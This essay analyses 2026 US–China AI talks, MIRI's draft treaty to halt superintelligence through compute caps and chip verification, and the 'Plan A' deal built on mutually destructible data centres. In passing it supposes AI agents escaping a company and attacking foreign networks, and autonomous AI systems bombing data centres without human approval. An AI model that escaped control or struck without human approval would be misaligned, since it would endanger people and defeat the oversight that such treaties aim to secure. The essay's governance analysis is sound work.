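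By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Shortly before the summit, Campbell wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that the two leaders might cooperate on its most dangerous risks. The outcome was close to that forecast. The governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. In the same talks, they agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended their trade truce by two months (The National, *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods*, 2026).

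Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Earlier arms agreements were more exact. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every test launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including the date, launch area and target area. A comparable AI agreement might require notice of any training run above a certain size. This would not limit training, but each side could check the other's honesty by comparing the notices with its own intelligence.

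Even a vague channel could be useful in an emergency. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Washington would want to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered the attack. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe this, since a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, the day the new American rule on renting chips came into force. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should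 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

That goes further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither country has to give up a chip or stop training a model to comply, and neither can easily tell whether a human in the other's command centre is deciding or just approving what a machine recommends. This may have been among the first promises the two governments made because it was easy to make, since it requires little of them and nobody can check it.

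Trump and Xi also discussed tariff cuts and agreed to maintain their trade truce, as BigGo Finance reported, but their disputes over chips remained. Their separate meeting with President Vladimir Putin of Russia the same day brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the surrounding conference, expected the two governments to build trust by starting with easier subjects such as farm goods, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Farm deals may not prepare them well for bargaining over compute, because a country can buy more soybeans without becoming weaker. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Ng expected Trump and Xi to meet again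 in Miami in December. They may therefore be bargaining over chip controls again before their officials have settled what counts as an AI incident.

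## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence: monitored chips and training limits

The 2026 summits did not limit training runs, but researchers had already drafted a treaty that would. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI built with today's methods to cause human extinction, published the draft in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China stop anyone, including themselves, from developing superintelligent AI, perhaps for decades. They accept that neither government is ready to sign, and they call their numbers best guesses.

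### What members would give up

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without notice |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must declare it within 120 days and keep it at a monitored site |
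| Research on stronger general-purpose AI or better AI chips | Monitored or banned |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, and the country gives up or disables its clusters |

The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP is far stricter than anything the companies have offered. California's SB 53 starts to apply at a level a hundred times higher, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about three times the limit to train its V3 model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can tell before a run what the finished model will be able to do.

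The cluster limit fits the training limits because sixteen H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner small enough to escape monitoring could therefore hardly carry out a banned run. Few hobbyists own that many chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so some universities would have to declare theirs.

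The treaty restricts research because a fixed FLOP cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, in which case inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The restrictions would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient chips. Nvidia could keep selling AI chips but might not be allowed to develop a better one. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain unrestricted.

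The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that did the daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments accepted it.

These terms should appeal to China, which would get as much say as the United States despite having a fraction of its compute. But the veto also covers surprise inspections. If American intelligence found a suspicious building in China, inspectors could enter only if China, as a council member, agreed. Either country could also block a ruling that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues took the idea of surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes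 ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes a council of fifteen countries that would approve inspections by majority vote. A great power might refuse to join a council that could outvote it, so a two-country version would probably be easier to sign but harder to enforce. Both governments would still have their own spies and satellites, and refusing to admit inspectors would arouse suspicion.

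### What members would keep, and who would be paid

Members would keep their chips and could continue running their existing models. Large data centres would stay where they are and remain privately owned, but they would be monitored. Owners of small clusters would move their chips to a larger monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another. Sales of the machines that make chips would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might otherwise join, build a chip industry and leave.

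Keeping so many chips in working order shortens the response window. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours. That much training would not produce a superintelligence, and nobody knows how much would. If it took 10²⁷ FLOP, the site would need about four months, which leaves time to enforce the treaty's deadlines of five days for answering a complaint and 24 hours for admitting inspectors. If it took 10²⁵, the site would need little more than a day. Scher and colleagues think dismantling the chips and their supply chain might extend the window to a decade or more, but they doubt this is worth losing the chips' safe uses.

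The paper gives no figures for compensation. It mentions that the US government could take chips by eminent domain and pay for them, but its plan mostly leaves chips with their owners. American companies might therefore get nothing for the training they could no longer do, like the owners of the gold mines that closed in 1942.

Small owners would do better. They are the hardest to find, so it makes sense to give them a reason to come forward. Governments could buy their chips or offer them cheap electricity at the monitored site, and could also buy broken chips so that nobody repaired them. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying 100,000 chips from small owners would cost about $3 billion, somewhat more than the rent a 100-megawatt site would lose by sitting idle for a year.

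The ban on better chips would also soften the owners' losses. With no newer chips to compete with, today's chips could earn money until they broke. But demand for them might fall sharply once nobody could train a leading AI model.

### Staying out, and leaving

Under the treaty, neither great power would pay the other, since each would get the other's restraint in return. Smaller countries would get supervised access to AI chips. MIRI also suggests letting these countries use the members' shared clusters and helping poorer countries with the cost of joining. The council members, initially the United States and China, would pay for the technical body.

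Members would refuse to sell outsiders almost all AI chips and chipmaking machines, and outsiders would need permission to buy other advanced chips, such as those in phones. Members could also ban imports of outsiders' AI services and impose sanctions. Given credible evidence that an outsider was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb it. They would promise not to retaliate against one another for such attacks.

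A country outside the treaty could overtake the members while they hold back. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. A chip embargo should work well against most countries outside the treaty. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the memory these processors need.

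This concentration also lets a few governments hold out for concessions. The embargo would be much less effective without the Netherlands, which has no seat on the council and could demand a lot in return for joining. Taiwan would find it difficult to sign a treaty led by Beijing because of its status. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear plants.

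MIRI expects the chips that outsiders already own to break down or become obsolete. But a chip becomes obsolete only when a better one replaces it, and the treaty would restrict work on better chips. Breakdowns alone would shrink outsiders' stocks slowly, since the research cluster that Zeoli described replaced fewer than 1% of its H100s a year. Outsiders with large stocks could therefore remain a problem for longer than MIRI suggests.

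A country that only wants to use AI has less reason to join, because it could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Suppose having its own chips is worth 10 to it, renting is worth 8, and the obligations of membership subtract 3. Joining would give it 7, so it would do better to stay out and rent. It would join if members refused to rent to outsiders, which Scher and colleagues mention as an option. Such a country does little harm by staying out, unless it also takes in researchers or companies that want to escape the rules.

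The embargo would be much less effective against the two founders, because American companies design most AI chips and China makes some of its own. To prevent cheating, each would have to rely mainly on the other's fear of a renewed race or an attack. The treaty therefore deals better with free-riding by small countries than with cheating by large ones.

Withdrawal has the same weakness. A country that left would have to place its clusters and chipmaking machines under control approved by the council, or permanently disable them. This would deter a small country from leaving, but might also deter it from joining, because it could never return to its starting position. Nobody could force the United States or China to comply without risking war. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters, but their draft doesn't include them.

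### Finding and counting the chips

Inspectors would have to check that declared chips were doing only what their owners said, and that nobody had a large undeclared stock. To find undeclared chips, they could start with sales records from server makers and from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei. They would compare these with a register of each cluster's location, chip types and serial numbers, which governments would update at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval before moving chips.

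Large sites are easy to find because of their size, heat and power lines. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity to check that they had not become data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

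Monitoring would begin on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 chips, within ten days at those with more than 1,000, and within a hundred days at those with more than 100. Finding the remaining sites would take about two years, although the treaty allows only 120 days. This delay is less serious because a few large sites hold most of the chips.

Smuggled chips are a bigger worry, because sales records may name the wrong owner. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Their owners have good reason not to report them, so offering amnesty and a fair price might recover more chips than a police search would.

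Any treaty based on counting chips would remain vulnerable to small hidden clusters and training spread across many sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues pessimistically assume that scattered training will work almost as well as training in one place. Checks would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

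### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips doesn't show whether they are running an existing model or training a new one. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which would let a site serve its customers but make it poorly suited to training.

A more thorough check would test the owner's account of what the chips had done. The owner would record each job, including its code, data and results, and give the inspectors a fingerprint of the record, like the one proposed for North Korea's list of nuclear sites. A network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips, would provide separate evidence. The inspectors would later rerun randomly chosen parts of the record on computers they trusted. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*,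 a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes such a system that could be fitted to existing data centres.

If 1% of the recorded work were false, 300 random samples would catch at least one false entry about 95% of the time. Sampling would not reveal work missing from the record, so inspectors would also measure the site's electricity use. If the chips had used enough electricity for 100 hours of work and the record accounted for only 80, the owner would have to explain the other 20.

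*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses several technical problems with such checks. One is that running the same job twice can give slightly different results, for example because the chips add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors need a way to tell these differences from cheating.

Owners also won't want a rival's inspectors to read their code and data. Harack and colleagues propose that the two countries jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. An owner would send encrypted records there, and computers inside would check them against the fingerprints, run the inspectors' tests and release only the results.

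### Chips that enforce the rules

Hardware could do some of the inspectors' work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out of the chip. This processor could certify that a training run had stayed under a FLOP limit without revealing the exact number. It could also block large jobs that had no valid licence. If someone interfered with the case, the device would erase the secret keys it used to sign its statements, and it could be designed to destroy the chip as well.

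The chip's owner or a group of governments could set the rules. Expiring licences would help with the commitment problem, because each country would need the other's continued consent to use its chips. In this respect they resemble Spaniel's yearly payments to a country that doesn't build weapons. But a government might also refuse to renew a licence to get its way in a trade dispute. Petrie and colleagues consider irrevocably allowing some kinds of work, which would limit that power.

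### How soon the checks could work

| Method | Present state | Expected time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales records, satellites and power data | In use for other purposes | Days or weeks for the largest sites |
| Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | Available, but of uncertain reliability | Little preparation |
| Network taps and other devices outside the chip | Mostly designs | As little as several months, according to Harack and colleagues |
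| Full checks on data-centre computing | Not possible today | A few years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues |
| New chips that enforce rules | Early research | Two to five years to develop, according to Scher and colleagues |

Once secure chips were ready, replacing the old ones might take another four years. Scher and colleagues hope that adding the new mechanisms to existing chips would take only one or two years. Even on that schedule, rule-enforcing hardware would arrive three to seven years after serious work began. Network taps could come sooner. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months using the Oxford design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, though such a device may not withstand a determined government.

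Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent methods: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six together would miss one in 64. The last three, which don't depend on new technology, would miss one in eight. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around the technical methods until researchers solve many remaining problems.

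These delays affect what members would get from the treaty, because it would require owners to switch off chips when inspectors can't confirm what they are doing. A strict reading of this rule could leave much of the world's AI hardware idle for years, at a cost of over $2 billion a year for each new 100-megawatt site at late-2026 rents. Scher and colleagues hope to avoid this with slow cables and inspectors who stay at the sites. Governments would have to decide whether these measures were good enough, and each would have reason to be stricter about others' data centres than its own.

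Military sites would be especially contentious. The treaty would let them use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might think this unfair.

More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss ways of producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The think tank IFP wants the United States to use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. That would fit MIRI's plan, in which the two governments would share information, set up secure channels and give notice of large training runs before they negotiated limits. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September covers only a small part of this.

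### Whose lead would the treaty freeze?

American critics could object that the treaty gives away their country's lead, which Scher and colleagues list among its drawbacks, while Chinese critics could object that it preserves that lead. Both would be partly right. New training runs would face the same limit everywhere, so America's extra compute would no longer produce better models. But companies would keep the large models they had already built and would not have to share them, and the United States would have more chips to run them on. The treaty sets no ratio of chips between the two countries, so they could still argue over one.

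Scher and colleagues reply that a lead isn't worth keeping if the race may kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade governments to stop. That depends on what else governments expect. Suppose Washington is sure of winning the race and values victory at 100, the treaty at 20 and extinction at −1,000. If it puts the chance of extinction at 10%, racing is worth −10 and it signs. At 5%, racing is worth 45 and it refuses. The two options are equal at about 7%, so with these values a fairly small disagreement about the danger determines whether Washington signs.

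### Can anyone check a research ban?

Developing a new training method may take only a few people and some computers, so a ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues reply that relatively few people can do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs the treaty allowed, since such methods would suggest forbidden research.

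MIRI also wants treaty members to fund safer jobs for former AI developers, which would make it more expensive for outsiders to recruit them. The precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which began giving former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work in 1994.

These measures would make a large secret programme risky, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers using ordinary computers to pursue a different approach to AI might escape notice. Their count of researchers also leaves out AI systems that do research, which can't be interviewed or offered asylum. As these systems improve, inspectors would need to know what existing models were being used for as well as whether anyone was training new ones.

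### What users would lose

People would keep the AI models they have today but miss many improvements, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues also expect costs to industry and financial markets, though they don't estimate them. They argue that the treaty would preserve much of AI's value, because companies could keep running existing models and the technical body could allow larger training runs for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses it judged safe. For example, a patient might get a better diagnostic system but not a better general-purpose assistant.

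Whether people can keep using their present models depends on when governments sign. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so people could safely keep using them. They also warned that if models could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control the use of finished models as well as limit training. Amodei's proposal in November 2026 to delay using new models to build their successors suggests that this is already a practical concern. A treaty signed now might therefore have to restrict some models that the 2025 draft would have allowed.

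## Plan A: a US–China deal secured by vulnerable data centres

MIRI's draft treaty would stop anyone from training stronger general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades. In July 2026 another American group, the AI Futures Project, proposed a deal that would let AI keep improving, though more slowly, while the world's stock of chips grew enormously. Its *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In this story, each country builds its new data centres where the other could destroy them.

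The AI Futures Project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Its new scenario describes "Plan A", which the group recommends but does not predict. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote a little of the scenario, it assumes that the American government makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests and try to get around the deal when it suits them.

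### What the deal requires

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal |
| 2030 | Monitoring is ready and the pause takes full effect |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better models up to a ceiling that both governments raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts |
| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AI systems they trust, which start work on superintelligence |

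The pause in the mid-2030s is meant to give researchers time to learn how to make stronger AI safe, with help from a vast number of expert-level AI systems. If they haven't succeeded by 2040, the pause can continue.

To enforce the ceiling, the two governments would need to know where the chips are. They would put auditors in the few factories that make AI chips and allow sales only to licensed customers. They would trace and monitor existing chips much as in MIRI's plan. They would then move these chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", that the other country's auditors could inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips.

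Smuggling could ruin the deal even if both governments were sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if Beijing doesn't know where its own smuggled chips are, it can't prove that nobody is using them in a secret project. China's ability to find these chips therefore matters more to the deal than the United States' ability to find them.

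Companies would also have to publish how they design and train their models, along with running logs of what their research data centres are doing, but they could keep the model weights private. Kokotajlo prefers this to visits by government auditors, because a company could cheat between visits or mislead a few officials. A rival company reading the logs would have the expertise to spot a dangerous experiment and a good reason to report it. He thinks this open research is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

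Customers' conversations are supposed to stay private, but the protection looks weak. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve customers under a firm promise to keep no records. If most work runs through AI, governments could read nearly everything. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of compute were private.

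### What each country gives up and gains

The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because Chinese companies could read American methods as soon as they were published. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession and one reason China might sign. In return, the deal would ensure that the United States kept more compute than China. China would have to admit American auditors and publish its own research.

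America's lead in compute would still shrink a great deal. According to Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the scenario starts with the United States holding 80% of the world's AI compute, China 8% and everyone else 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%, so the United States goes from having ten times as much compute as China to less than twice as much. Kokotajlo is right that the United States keeps its lead, but an American official might value the smaller lead less.

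Both countries would also become much richer. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and the governments use tradable limits on compute to stop it growing faster. Only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37, and a government dividend supports the rest. Other countries that join get data centres, access to the models and a share of the income.

Kokotajlo doubts that China's present leaders would sign the deal, because they probably think their position will improve with time and don't worry much about losing control of AI. He expects them to want a deal if they start to fear the technology or conclude they can't catch up. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place, and Plan A would leave it second in compute. Kokotajlo says the two governments could adjust the terms until both found them acceptable.

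### A hidden project and the authors' odds

The AI Futures Project tests the deal mainly by asking whether a country could win by cheating. In one branch of the scenario, China hides a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents under a hydroelectric power station. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those are doing AI research, so the hidden project has about 1/200 of the computing power of open research. The AI Futures Project thinks the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, and gives it a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough.

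Half a million chips may be too low an estimate. If the search missed 1.5% of 200 million chips, it would miss 3 million. The group's own middle estimate is that China could divert about 1.5 million in the year before a deal, though that doesn't allow for the chance of getting caught.

The hidden project could also copy the open research. To limit this, Plan A relies mainly on adding chips to improve AI and restricts new algorithms, which, unlike data centres, can leak to a secret site. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread wanted the governments to go further and restrict what researchers may publish, in case someone finds a method that needs very little compute. Kokotajlo replied that this would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could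 secretly use it.

Kokotajlo has a broader reply to people who worry about hidden projects. If 500,000 chips were enough to build superintelligence in two years, companies with hundreds of times as many could do it in a few months, so the race without a deal would be even more frightening. This is a good reason to want a deal, but if AI can improve that quickly, a deal is also easier to cheat on.

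A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised the separate problem that China might sign and cheat even if it expected its hidden project to fail, because the deal would slow the United States down in the meantime. The project's odds of winning would then be a poor guide to whether China would start it.

Plan A's authors put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives their range as 3–15% and adds that they see a 48% chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the chance of adoption is 10%, there is about a 5% chance that governments adopt the deal and it lasts ten years without serious impairment. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A, but recommends it because he thinks the alternatives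 are worse.

### Data centres as hostages

The growing stock of chips is dangerous because, if the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster than the one it had prevented. Davidson compares the extra compute to dry tinder piled up in a city threatened by fire. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The authors estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

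Plan A would secure the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal breaks down, each country can destroy the other's new data centres, which would return both to roughly the compute they had before the deal. Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this and would use both. The first is to design the chips so they stop working without regular codes from the rival country. The second is to put the buildings within the rival's reach, with American data centres in Mongolia, beside China, and Chinese ones in Canada. If troops arrived to seize a site, its staff would probably wreck the chips before the troops could capture them. Sending troops to a nearby site would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres in Virginia.

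Rulers who couldn't rely on each other's promises once exchanged hostages, often members of their own families. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a stable nuclear balance is a modern version of this practice, with whole populations as the hostages. Each government only has to trust that the other wants to protect its own people. Schelling also explained why some weapons make the balance less stable. A missile that can destroy the other side's missiles gives its owner a reason to fire first, whereas one that can hit only cities doesn't, because the other side can still fire back.

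By this standard, Plan A is fairly stable as long as the codes work. If the US destroyed China's data centres, China could still shut down American data centres by withholding its codes. But a country that had secretly disabled the switch on its own chips, and could defend its data centres, might strike first and lose little.

### When the hostage deters

To use invented numbers, suppose the new data centres are worth 150 to the United States and 60 to China, whose economy depends on them less. If either country broke out successfully, it would gain 200 and the other would lose 300. If one country destroys the other's data centres, the other retaliates.

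If China is sure that the United States has begun a breakout, it destroys the American data centres, because it would lose 300 by doing nothing and only 60 when the United States retaliates. The United States expects this and keeps to the deal, because it would lose 150 by breaking out. It would break out if it saw less than a 57% chance that China would react in time, because the possible gain of 200 would then outweigh the possible loss of 150.

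Vulnerable data centres are less useful as a deterrent when China isn't sure whether the United States is breaking out. China would lose 60 by destroying the American data centres and 300 from an American breakout, so destroying them is worthwhile only if it thinks a breakout is more than 20% likely. The United States has more to lose from retaliation, so it would need to think a Chinese breakout is more than 50% likely. It is therefore easier to cheat against the country that depends more on its data centres.

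That country also has more reason to fear an attack when nobody has cheated. Suppose China, as a rival, counts each unit of American loss as half a unit of gain for itself. It would then gain 75 and lose 60 by destroying everyone's data centres, so it would strike.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss if both countries' new data centres go | 150 | 60 |
| Chance of a breakout above which it would punish | 50% | 20% |
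| Value it must put on each unit of the rival's loss before striking first pays | 2.5 | 0.4 |

If both countries depended equally on their data centres, neither would strike first unless it cared more about inflicting losses than avoiding them. The critic on LessWrong expects American politicians to reject the arrangement because of this danger.

But the United States might also be tempted to end the deal. In the scenario, each country keeps in "cold storage", safe from destruction, as much compute as it held before the deal. Davidson calculates that destroying the rest would reduce China's compute from about half that of the United States to a tenth. A Chinese leader who cared about economic damage and an American president who cared about relative compute could each see an advantage in ending the deal.

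### Would the victim carry out the threat?

Davidson argues that the fear of retaliation deters the victim of an AI breakout from punishing the cheat, instead of deterring the breakout. The victim still has its data centres, and will lose them if it does punish the cheat. A country hit by nuclear missiles, by contrast, has already lost much of what it might have saved by holding back.

The plan places chip factories and robots, as well as data centres, in zones that the rival can destroy, because a country that cheated could quickly rebuild if its factories survived. By the late 2030s, Davidson says, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. The attack might still not stop the cheating country from winning if that country had already copied its new model and methods somewhere safe.

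Kokotajlo accepts that destroying the data centres would have a huge cost, but he sees this as an advantage because governments would otherwise threaten to do it over tariffs. He wants a government to destroy them only when it fears something even worse, and to settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. He argues that if a country broke out of the deal and its rivals didn't think the danger justified destroying the data centres, the danger would probably be lower than in today's race. This argument depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something that turns out to be very dangerous.

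The victim would also need to act quickly. With 2033 levels of compute, a government that took five days to decide would use up a third of a two-week intelligence explosion. By 2040, five days would be far too long. Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the deal, without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy before anyone could stop it.

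His other suggestion is to ban new data centres and chip factories at first, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal failed, the countries would need years of building before they had the compute for a very fast race. They could also switch to adding chips later, whereas a country that had already built the data centres would be very reluctant to destroy them. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra compute would also let companies use safer designs that need perhaps ten times as much.

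Adding more countries would complicate the threat. If Europe caught up, it would presumably build some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither power alone could then stop a European breakout, and China and Europe together could attempt one that the United States couldn't stop.

The host countries would gain power too. Kokotajlo thinks Mongolia might welcome the data centres because they would give it a say in how AI develops. If Canada refused, he thinks another country would probably agree. Friedman objects that the plan treats these countries as convenient locations and overlooks that they would bargain for themselves. Friedman also warns that during a false alarm, a government could be tempted to seize or destroy valuable, exposed sites before it lost its own.

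### Recognising a breakout

Plan A has the same weakness as the threat of sabotage, in that a breakout is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. The critic on LessWrong compares it to a world in which governments learned of a missile launch from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing, rather than from radar. In the example above, if American experts were evenly split on whether China had begun a breakout, punishing China and waiting would be equally bad for the United States.

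The plan responds to this problem with open research. If everyone can read the logs, outside scientists and rival companies can start arguing about a suspicious experiment at once, and governments will hear from both sides. This should help when researchers record their experiments honestly, but less if a company falsifies the logs or describes dangerous work as safety research. Even with honest logs, experts could agree on what a company was doing and still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

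### No procedure for disputes

In the scenario, such a dispute begins in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Existing safety checks test a model before release, so they wouldn't cover what it learned later. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, while American ones want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States.

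*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it describes in detail how each country could wreck the other's economy but gives no procedure for settling a disagreement before that point. Agreements normally replace some of the bargaining by force with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was designed to do. The critic doubts that such a procedure would be easy to add, because each country would reject one that favoured the other, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

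One of the authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and had deliberately left it loose. They would welcome a better system, but think that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on today's race even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. The critic answered that the lack of rules would make governments less likely to sign. The critic argued that the danger from AI is uncertain and spread across the world, whereas signing would give a rival definite power over the country's economy, and that rival might later have an unstable president.

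The critic's argument is stronger, because the plan doesn't settle what happens while the governments argue. If a company may continue until both governments agree to stop it, either one can protect a dangerous experiment. Requiring the company to wait until both agree to let it continue would instead allow either to block useful work to win a concession on something else. When the only final remedy is destruction, the country that would lose less from it can hold out for longer, which in the example above would be China.

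### Concessions that could lose Washington

Friedman argues that the two countries' shared fear of AI doesn't resolve their disagreement over relative power. China would like the deal because it would get American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the terms the United States is most likely to refuse. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better verification wouldn't help, because each government would dislike the terms even if it trusted the other to keep them.

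If Washington would accept no less than 70% of the two countries' combined AI power, and Beijing no less than 40%, no division could satisfy both. Plan A tries to get around this by giving China algorithms and the United States a lead in compute, which could work if each country valued what it gained more than what it gave up. But both countries want algorithms and compute, and anything that helps one in a future conflict hurts the other. A division acceptable to both is more likely to exist if both come to think that racing would be disastrous, since each would then accept a smaller share.

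A government also has less reason to sign if it expects to win. The critic on LessWrong puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and doubts that it will grow. China already leads in areas including batteries, electricity and industrial robots, so its leaders may see no need for such an intrusive deal. The author who replied agreed that this would give China less reason to sign, but said it would give the United States more. The best chance for a deal may therefore come when neither side is confident of winning.

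Washington would also have to consider what would happen if the deal failed. Davidson, who is broadly sympathetic to the plan, fears that nobody would destroy the data centres and that China would then enter a renewed race with American algorithms, stronger industry and far more compute than before. He wants a version that does more to preserve the current balance, but such a version would revive Beijing's objection.

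An American president couldn't order all this alone. Private companies own the chips and data centres, Congress controls the money, and the Senate must approve treaties. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side could reverse, and a third party to settle disputes.

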